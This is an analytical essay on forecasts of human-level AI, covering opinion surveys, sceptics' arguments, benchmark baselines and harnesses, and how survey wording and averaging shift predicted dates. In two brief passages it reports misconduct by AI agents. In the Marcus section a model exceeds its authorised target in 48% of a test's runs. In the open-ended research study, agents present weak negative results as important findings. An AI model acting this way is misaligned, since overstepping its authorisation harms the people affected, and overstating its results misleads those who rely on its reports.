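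Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of AI experts in 2024. The groups differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions, but both wanted more personal control over AI.

A more recent comparison by Anthropic found the widest gap. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expected that AI "will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030". The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August and weighted the results to represent the country, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees the same month.

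Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, and the share rose to 44%. Sampling error is not a plausible explanation for a five-point rise between groups of this size, so either opinion changed quickly or the two polls differed in some way.

A Nobel-level discovery is an awkward measure of human-level performance. Almost no one ever makes one, so in that sense the standard is far above matching most people. But a system could make one great discovery in chemistry and still be useless at bookkeeping. People could also disagree about how much human help an AI could have and still count as "able to make" such a discovery.

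On average, US workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of workers, put the share at 80% or higher.

### Why Anthropic's staff and the public disagree

Anthropic employees and the public mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought current AI could already plan, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten employees expected AI to be able to do so by itself by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. If this gap arose because people who build AI know more about what it can do, we would expect the two groups to disagree widely about today's systems too.

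Employees may also have better information about that than most of the public, since they see each model before release and work at a company where METR found real evidence of acceleration, though they can't know how long the acceleration will last.

Using AI at work accounts for part of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use it for work, 56% expected AI to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery. The share was 28% among Americans who had never tried AI tools and 96% among Anthropic's staff.

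US workers in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI expected it to be able to do 40% of their work, 12 percentage points more than US workers overall. The gap between US workers overall and Anthropic's staff is 47 points, so a technical job and regular AI use together account for only about a quarter of it.

Money might explain some of the rest. Anthropic, an interested party, paid for the comparison and chose what to publish. Its employees had little to gain from exaggerating in an internal poll, but people who have staked their careers on a technology may find it easier to believe in.

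A third group, 23,075 visitors to the website of the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, chose to answer the same questions. Their answers give some idea of how much self-selection contributes. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers about AI's abilities, adoption and effects on work into an economic model. The median American's answers implied US economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, the median employee's 17.1% and the visitors' 12.5%. The visitors were closer to the staff than to the public, though most of them presumably didn't work at Anthropic. People interested enough in AI to visit the site seem to have high expectations of it, whether or not they stand to profit.

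Selection could also explain why Karger and colleagues found almost no gap between AI specialists and everyone else. Only 27 of their specialists worked in industry, at a range of companies, and they averaged their forecasts with those of 25 policy researchers. More than five months later, Sacher and colleagues polled a single company known for expecting rapid progress. NDTV's headline mistakenly treats the 91% as the view of "AI insiders" in general.

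The groups may also understand the same words differently. In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov, and The Decoder reported that about three-quarters rated AI at least as good as people at research. Less than a year later, only about a quarter thought AI could design, run and publish a study like a professional. Public opinion of AI's abilities is unlikely to have fallen that far while expectations for the future were rising, so most people probably take "research" to mean looking something up.

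## The case that rising scores do not show human-level performance is near

Most people who doubt that AGI is close accept that AI models have improved quickly on tests. They argue that the tests leave out something the models still lack, though they disagree about what it is.

### LeCun on language and the physical world

Yann LeCun argues that AI systems lack the ability to predict the results of their own actions. LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, and was chief AI scientist at Meta. He later founded AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models, so he, like the laboratory leaders, has a commercial stake in the argument.

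In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that no robot could do what a 10-year-old can do without training. He added that no car could fully drive itself, though teenagers learn to drive in a few hours of practice. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) quotes his conclusion that language "turns out to be easy" for machines but the real world does not.

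According to LeCun, a language model can learn by predicting the next symbol in a text and checking the answer, because text consists of a limited number of distinct symbols. The physical world is continuous and much less predictable. Someone who pushes an open bottle of water knows that it may fall over but can't say in which direction. In 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, LeCun argues that people plan by imagining roughly what each action would lead to, while a language model picks the words that sound most like a good plan. The article gives the example of asking whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to get there too.

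LeCun also compares how much data models and children take in. In IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he estimates that a large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion word-like pieces of text. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or 115 terabytes in total. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

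The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. What a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes are redundant. Children blind from birth miss almost all of this data and still develop human intelligence. Many leading models now train on images as well as text.

GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence against LeCun. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, recorded them in its own shorthand and planned several moves ahead. When the testers let it run code, it wrote a program to check its predictions against the game's actual results. This looks very much like the planning that LeCun says language models can't do. But the games are turn-based and the same move always has the same result, so success in them is little evidence that the model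 could drive or do housework.

LeCun's robotics examples therefore support later dates for HLMI and FAOL, which include physical work. They are much less relevant to forecasts that exclude it, such as LEAP's date for AGI or the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher. In June 2026 LeCun also predicted that by early 2027 everyone would see the need for a new approach, though they would not necessarily have one.

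### Whether bigger models are enough

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than 20 years that neural networks, the technology behind language models, are not enough by themselves. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports on a November interview in which he accused AI companies of misleading the public about where their progress comes from. He says that since late 2023 they have added conventional programming around their models while giving the impression that they are only building bigger models.

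The program around a model, called a harness, carries out the model's requests, gives it access to tools and selects the information it receives. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its programming assistant, Claude Code. The harness had more than 500,000 lines of code. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request, the harness carries it out and the model continues.

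The number of lines doesn't show how much of the assistant's ability comes from the harness. If a model and its harness together did an accountant's job, an employer would hardly care how much each contributed. Marcus's point matters mainly for forecasts that assume more computing power alone will continue the trend.

Many researchers share his doubts about that assumption. AAAI (2025) published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers, along with a survey of 475 people, 67% of them academics, according to The Decoder. TechSpot reported that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The panel listed long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for past events among the weaknesses of current AI systems.

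Results on an older puzzle test, ARC-AGI-1, support the majority's view. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score stayed at around 34%. Then researchers found ways for a model to adapt or search for a solution while working on a puzzle. The best competition score rose to 55.5% in 2024, and at the end of that year a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 88%, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per task.

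Scaling alone had failed, but other methods overcame the obstacle within a year. Someone can therefore agree with the 76% and still expect AGI soon, as some respondents to the Cybernews poll did. The AAAI survey is also more than 18 months old, and the "current approaches" in its question are now slightly out of date.

### Who sets the human baseline

*VISTA* (2026) compares AI systems with people on three benchmarks, each with a different kind of human baseline. The table also includes ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1.

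| Benchmark | People tested | What counts as the human level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 members of the public | 62% of attempts, or 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public | Median number of moves among those who finished the level |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | Median score of everyone who played |
| Baby Vision | 16 adults with degrees | Average accuracy |

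Sixteen graduates are too few to show what people in general can do. The ARC tests used far more people, but the human level on those tests is still hard to determine.

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues paid people $115–150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. The participants worked alone and spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each attempt. They succeeded in 8,277 of 13,405 attempts, or 62%. Other ways of counting give 66% and 75%.

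Looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so skipping it after that counted as a failure. People who wanted more $5 bonuses had good reason to skip hard puzzles, so the average may understate what people could do if they had to persist.

The 100% figure has the opposite problem. Chollet and colleagues kept a task only if at least two people had solved it, and between two and ten people tried each one. To score 100%, one person would have to solve every task that any two people had solved. A model that scored 70% would beat the average attempt by eight points and still appear 30 points below the human level.

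ARC-AGI-3 has a similar gap. ARC Prize scores models on how many moves they need compared with people, but the comparison leaves out anyone who failed to finish the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% under the less favourable of its two set-ups, which suggests that it had passed the average tester, although its score came from a different set of games and OpenAI wants its models to look good.

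Weak baselines are therefore a good reason to distrust claims that a model has reached the human level, but they can also make models look worse than they are. On both ARC tests, the usual threshold of 100% exaggerates how far models are behind ordinary people.

Better reporting would settle some of these disputes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people set the human baseline, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. Developers must also report differences between the human and AI versions of the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from three developers against the standard and found that the developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and a few not at all.

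### Harnesses and faulty tests

Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from two harnesses. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI found that this harness discarded its models' private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and summarises long conversations instead of dropping the oldest messages.

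Astra can also spend more or less effort on reasoning. Changing the harness made much more difference:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. It is unclear why low effort did worse than no reasoning on the Standard harness.

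OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Retaining its reasoning and summarising long conversations raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives every company's model the same conditions and that a future AGI should be able to cope with them. But people don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of the human testers. The testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, and a separate harness let Astra run code.

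Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. Sceptics are right to object to the first comparison, but the second still shows a large improvement between two models released in the same year.

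Faults in a benchmark can distort scores too. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that developers had widely used to compare models. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Because faulty tests lower scores and seeing problems in training raises them, simply shifting a trend line up or down would not correct it. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

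### Success half the time

METR's time horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview falls by a factor of at least five, from at least 16 hours to three hours and six minutes, when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

METR's curve allows a rough estimate for higher success rates. Two points are enough to find its steepness, β. At 80% success, (t/h)^β must equal 0.25, so if the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours:

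β = ln(0.25) / ln(3.1 / 16) ≈ 0.84

The same curve then gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | about 71 minutes |
| 95% | about 29 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The last three rows extend the curve well beyond the two published horizons, and a few badly designed tasks could make a model look less reliable than it is. If the 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the curve is flatter and the 99% horizon is even shorter. A model that sometimes completes two days' work may still make mistakes on jobs that take a few minutes.

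People who expect AGI soon can reply that reliability is improving too. Extending the horizon at 99% success from four minutes to 16 hours would take nearly eight doublings, or about two years and seven months if the horizon doubles every four months. On that view, unreliability delays human-level performance but doesn't prevent it. The calculation assumes that the curve keeps its shape, and METR's two figures for one model aren't enough to show that it does.

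A second reply is that a model can try again. Four independent attempts with a 50% chance each give a 94% chance of at least one success. Retrying works well when software can test each answer. Elsewhere, someone has to recognise the right one, and some mistakes are impossible to undo.

ShellBench, published in November 2026, tests agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) on everyday work of this kind. The agents deal with emails, calendars, receipts and bills, some of which are out of date or fraudulent. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, the researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra, the best performer, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. Agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts at one task, and overlooked the need to collect a child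 from school in 79.5% of attempts at another.

The news report gives no human baseline, so it isn't clear how often a human assistant would make the same mistakes. Requiring three successes in a row is also a strict standard. Someone who got each task right 79% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would pass about half of them.

Marcus also objects to what today's agents do when they go wrong. In response to several incidents in which agents had caused harm, Marcus (2026) argued in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* that they "simply cannot be trusted" and compared them to a car with defective brakes. OpenAI reports that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test based on one such incident, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards. That is a large improvement, but it comes from the company's own test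 of one kind of misbehaviour.

### Tidy tests and open-ended work

A benchmark task usually comes with clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check. Many professional jobs also require people to decide which problem to solve and when to give up on an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on these skills, using the questions from two research papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published. The agents could not find the answers online, and the researchers who had spent months on the same questions could judge the agents' work.

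The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and six days. It could search the internet, delegate work to other agents and have AI tools review its drafts. The original authors then graded the agent's two papers as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

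The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault they met, although nine of 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who also found some minor results interesting and recognised the agents' first ideas as similar to their own.

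The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the negative results as important findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they responded by adding caveats to their claims without changing their basic approach. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

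Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work. NeurIPS often rejects papers by human researchers too. When the conference ran its review process twice on the same papers, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. But the decision is much more likely to change for a borderline paper than for one that scored 1 or 2. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness and found nearly all the same problems.

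This is the most persuasive of the sceptics' four arguments, because it concerns the kind of work that AI would have to automate for progress to speed up as the AI Futures Project expects. Progress could still speed up a lot before AI can do that work, since an agent that can do all the engineering could save researchers a great deal of time while they supply the judgement. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a score that a computer can check.

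### Benchmarks that sceptics once cited

Some of the sceptics' best evidence has come from tests that models seemed unable to pass, but several of those tests didn't stay difficult for long. The table uses figures from ARC Prize and Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 34%, early 2024 | 98%, 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
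| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 |

The two FrontierMath scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the benchmark between them. The corrections affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but they can't plausibly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

ARC Prize had also expected that even after models could finish its games, they would need many more moves than people to learn the rules. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

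Some sceptics discount the rising scores altogether. In *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, Riemer and Peter (2026) noted that the best score on that exam had risen from 8% to 38.3% in about a year, and concluded that models had only got better at the kinds of questions it contained. But anyone who holds that no score could count as progress towards human-level performance can't also cite low scores as evidence that it is far away.

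The arguments about reliability and open-ended work still hold as scores rise, because both are based on observed failures when models attempted work. These failures are evidence against the claim that the models of 2026 can already do most cognitive work as well as people, but they are weaker evidence about 2028 or 2030, because ShellBench and the two research papers don't show how fast the failures are becoming rarer. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models, which would start to show that trend.

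## How question wording and averaging change the predicted date

Benchmark results depend on what the testers count as the human level. Forecast dates do too, and they also depend on how a survey words its questions and how its analysts combine the answers. All the dates below come from what AI researchers told ESPAI in October 2023, and each is the year in which the chance of human-level performance reaches 50%:

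| Question and method | 50% date |
| --- | --- |
| HLMI, fixed-probabilities framing only | 2040 |
| HLMI, both framings | 2047 |
| HLMI, fixed-years framing only | 2057 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, using the median | 2073 |
| FAOL, both framings | 2116 |

The first and last dates are 76 years apart, although nobody changed their mind and no new evidence arrived between them.

### Two definitions of HLMI

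Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for their 2012 and 2013 survey so that respondents wouldn't associate it with any camp in the debate about AI. AI Impacts uses the same term for a much stricter milestone.

| | Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | ESPAI's HLMI | ESPAI's FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Most professions | Every task | Every occupation |
| Standard | As good as a typical human | Better than human workers | Better than human workers |
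| Cost | Not mentioned | Cheaper than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| Respondents must assume no major disruption to science | Yes | Yes | No |

Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most". It could mean more than half of the professions on a list, or the professions in which most people work. A machine that could replace drivers, shop assistants, cleaners and office clerks might meet the second definition long before the first. One expert they contacted also objected to being unable to say what a "typical human" was. The typical adult can't perform surgery, so the phrase presumably means a typical surgeon there, but Müller and Bostrom didn't specify this in the question.

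Their definition is stricter than ESPAI's in one respect, because it seems to require a single system that can do the work of most professions, whereas ESPAI's allows a different machine for each task.

The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey expected HLMI about 27 years after the survey, compared with 45 years in the first ESPAI. Müller and Bostrom's easier definition probably explains part of the difference, but the two surveys also reached different people. Seth Baum's small 2009 survey gives a cleaner comparison because the same 21 people dated three milestones. According to Müller and Bostrom, the group gave a 50% chance of a machine passing an exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing a Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. Someone could have reported any of these years as the group's date for human-level AI. Metaculus's two AGI questions and LEAP's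 comparison with top professionals produce similar differences today.

### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

ESPAI's questions about HLMI and FAOL look almost equivalent. Both exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. If machines can do every task, they should be able to perform every occupation, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year.

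The aggregate forecasts show the reverse. They give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, when FAOL is still below 20%, and FAOL doesn't reach 50% until 2116. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asks whether researchers really expect the world to get AI that does everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations".

Probably no researcher gave both answers, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different respondents. But it chose at random who got which question, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. A 69-year gap is far too large to be due to chance, and something about the questions must have caused it.

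Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". They suggest that it may be a pure framing effect, or that respondents may not see tasks and occupations as so closely connected. They also point out two differences between the sets of questions:

- Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".
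- Before the FAOL question, respondents date the automation of four named occupations. They then think of an occupation that they expect to be among the last to go, and date that too.

A rough calculation suggests that the first difference can't explain much of the gap. Among people who saw the fixed-years framing, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and FAOL only a 10% chance within 50. If the two milestones are the same and a major disruption would prevent both, respondents would need to expect at least an 80% chance of such a disruption to get from 50% down to 10%, since 0.2 × 50% = 10%. Few researchers are likely to be that pessimistic.

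The second difference is a more promising explanation. Someone who has just tried to name the last job that machines will master has a hard case in mind when answering the FAOL question. The phrase "every task" in the HLMI question includes that case too, but doesn't prompt respondents to think of it. If this is the explanation, the FAOL date may be the more carefully considered one.

Another explanation is that people count customers' trust, professional licences and legal responsibility as part of an occupation, even after AI Impacts has told them to think only about feasibility. The HLMI date would then be the better guide to what machines can do. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because the two sets of questions differ in several ways. AI Impacts could test the effect of the earlier questions by asking a random half of the FAOL group about full automation first.

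The gap has narrowed from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 56 in the latest one, but Portfolio reports that the researchers still consider its cause unclear.

### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

Within each question, the framing also changes the date. In 2023, people who saw the fixed-probabilities framing gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, compared with 34 years for people who saw the fixed-years framing. AI Impacts also assigned these framings at random.

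Those two figures come from fitted curves, but the effect is just as clear in the answers themselves. Tom Adamczewski published them in 2024 in a reanalysis for AI Impacts. These are the median answers from people who had to name the number of years:

| Fixed-probabilities framing | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | 5 | 20 | 50 |
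| FAOL | 40 | 70 | 100 |

These are the median answers from people who had to name the probability:

| Fixed-years framing | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| FAOL | 0% | 2% | 10% |

The median respondent in the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The median respondent in the second group gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

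The same thing happens with single occupations. For retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

It isn't clear why the fixed-years framing leads to later dates. The years on the form may suggest a reasonable range, so someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years spreads the probability across that range. People may also be reluctant to give a high probability to something that has never happened. With fixed years, they can stay at 50% or 60% for the last date, but with fixed probabilities they have to name a year by which they would be 90% sure.

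If the years on the form affect the answers, HLMI and FAOL are even harder to compare, because the longest period is 40 years for one and 50 for the other. Grace and colleagues say this difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey and they kept it so the results would stay comparable.

The fixed-years answers also give very little information about when the probability of FAOL will reach 50%. The last year on the form was 2073, and at least half of the group gave FAOL a 10% chance or less by then. For these people, the 50% year depends on how the fitted curve continues after their last answer, so the 2116 date depends partly on the choice of curve.

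Grace and colleagues count framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. If an apparently unimportant change of wording can double the predicted wait for HLMI, the answer to any one version of the question is a poor guide to the truth. In an extreme case they cite from other research, college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the researchers gave them examples of the odds of other unlikely events.

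Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the predicted dates, because AI Impacts asks the same questions in the same two framings each time. Even the longer of the two HLMI forecasts in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The FAOL date also moved earlier by more than chance would be likely to produce (p = .0052 in the fixed-probabilities group). Readers can therefore be fairly confident that researchers' expectations moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, even if the predicted dates of 2047 and 2116 are unreliable.

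### Fitting a curve to three answers

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers because it needs a full curve to combine the two framings, since one group chose its own years and the other chose its own probabilities. The gamma distribution spreads a person's probability over future years according to this formula:

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

Here t is the number of years from the survey, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The chance that the milestone has arrived by year t is the area under this curve up to t. Only k and θ can vary. The shape, k, controls how lopsided the curve is, and the scale, θ, stretches it over a longer or shorter period.

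A gamma curve has two parameters, so fitting it to two of a person's answers determines its value at the third. Suppose someone gave exactly the median answers for FAOL, which were 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 and 90% in 100. A curve with k = 6.5 and θ = 11.3 matches the first two. The fit is reasonable, but the curve gives only about 83% at 100 years, where the person answered 90%, and doesn't reach 90% until about 112 years.

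AI Impacts doesn't insist on matching any two points exactly. It chooses the curve with the smallest total squared error:

error = (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

The p's are the respondent's probabilities and the q's are the curve's probabilities for the same years. Adamczewski found that this rule can produce very poor fits near 0% and 100%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That turns odds of nine to one into odds of about 7,000 to one, yet the rule penalizes it no more than a change from 50% to 60%. When the curve couldn't fit all three points, it often matched two closely and missed the third by a lot. He estimates that the rule produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers.

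He prefers a measure called log loss:

log loss = −Σ [pᵢ ln(qᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)]

On this measure, changing 90% to 99.98% is about 25 times as bad as changing 50% to 60%. He also replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass through all three points. He developed the curves himself and the method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so others could check his results.

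None of this changed the aggregate forecast much. Most of the original fits were acceptable, though Adamczewski says he still doesn't fully understand why the bad ones have so little effect. The use of the gamma distribution is therefore a weak reason to doubt the 2047 date, even though it misrepresents some respondents' views.

### How to average people who disagree

Analysts then combine hundreds of curves into one by averaging either the years that people give for a fixed probability or the probabilities that they give for a fixed year.

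Averaging the years works badly because nobody can give a date earlier than the present, but there is no limit on how late a date can be. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, and the mean of the same answers was 2081. They left out the seven answers of "never", which would have made a mean impossible to calculate. AI Impacts kept such answers in 2023 and recorded them as 100 million years. The mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL in the fixed-probabilities group was therefore about 784,000 years. Three answers of "never" in a group of nearly 400 people are enough to produce a mean that large.

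AI Impacts avoids this problem by averaging the probabilities for each year. There are several ways to do it:

- The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of people. AI Impacts uses this one.
- The median takes the middle probability.
- The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). It multiplies the odds of all n people together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

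Suppose three researchers estimate the chance of HLMI by 2048, and the most sceptical of them becomes more certain:

| Three estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, 10%, 60% | 23.7% | 10% | 10.6% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 60% | 23.4% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 0%, 10%, 60% | 23.3% | 10% | 0% |

In the first row, the odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 3/2. Their product is 0.00168, and its cube root is 0.119, which converts to a probability of 0.119 / 1.119 = 10.6%.

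When the sceptic's forecast goes from 1% to 0.1%, a tenfold drop, the arithmetic mean hardly changes and the median doesn't change at all. The geometric mean of odds falls by half, which is right only if the sceptic has good reasons for being so sure and isn't just overconfident. In the last row, one person's forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the others forecast.

That last problem rules out the geometric mean for ESPAI. For nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and many respondents gave those answers directly. An analyst could raise answers below, say, 1% to 1% and lower those above 99% to 99%, but the result depends heavily on the limits chosen. Adamczewski found that the arithmetic mean gives roughly the same forecast as the geometric mean with limits of about 10% and 90%. Using the arithmetic mean is therefore a little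 like treating anyone who is more than 90% sure as only 90% sure. He finds this odd because the fixed-probabilities framing asks people for the years in which they would be 10% and 90% sure.

The mean and the median also produce curves of different shapes. For early years, most researchers give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which pulls the mean above the median. For much later years, most are nearly certain the milestone will have been reached but a few still doubt it, which pulls the mean below the median. The median curve therefore starts lower and climbs faster, which makes researchers as a group look more certain about the date.

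The averaging method matters most for forecasts of full automation of labor (FAOL), because opinions about it are so divided. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of forecasts near 0% and another near 100%, so an average of about 50% describes a view that few of the researchers hold.

### Adamczewski's combined forecast

Adamczewski made four changes to the original analysis and rated each one:

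| Change | Effect | His confidence that it is an improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show the range of individual forecasts | High, on how people understand the results | Very high |
| Combine HLMI and FAOL | High, on how people understand the results | Moderate |
| Use the median instead of the mean | High, on the numbers | Very low |
| Use flexible curves instead of gamma curves | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

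He chose the median mainly because it gives the same result whether he applies it to years or to probabilities. He is very unsure about using it, and calls the arithmetic mean a reasonable option.

The next table compares his forecast with the original method:

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
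| Both combined, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 date for FAOL comes from his own chart of the original method, while the published paper gives 2116. The arithmetic mean produces 2843 because a large minority of respondents think FAOL is centuries away or will never happen, and the average can't reach 80% until some of their curves begin to rise.

The 50% date moves from 2047 to 2073 almost entirely because he combined the HLMI and FAOL questions. When he applied his new method to each question separately, the 50% dates were very similar to the original ones. Taking the median mainly affects the early and late parts of the curve, which is why his 80% date is earlier than either of the original ones.

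He argues for combining the questions because they ask about the same thing in different words. AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers for that reason, so anyone who objects to merging tasks with occupations should also object to the 2047 date. He also thinks readers will remember only one number whatever the researchers do, and that publishing two lets people pick the one they prefer.

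Adamczewski's argument is reasonable, but the combined date should be treated as cautiously as the others. He resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight, although more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question. Giving each person equal weight would have produced an earlier date. If respondents took the FAOL question to be about more than what machines can do, including their answers makes 2073 too late as a forecast of capability. No respondent gave a date for "all tasks or occupations", and Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable.

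Adamczewski is surest about replacing the narrow confidence interval on the original charts with the range that contains the middle half of the individual forecasts. A casual reader could mistake the narrow interval for agreement among the forecasters. For 2048, a quarter of them gave full automation a chance below 1% and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. He chose the middle half because a range with 95% of the forecasts would have covered almost the entire chart.

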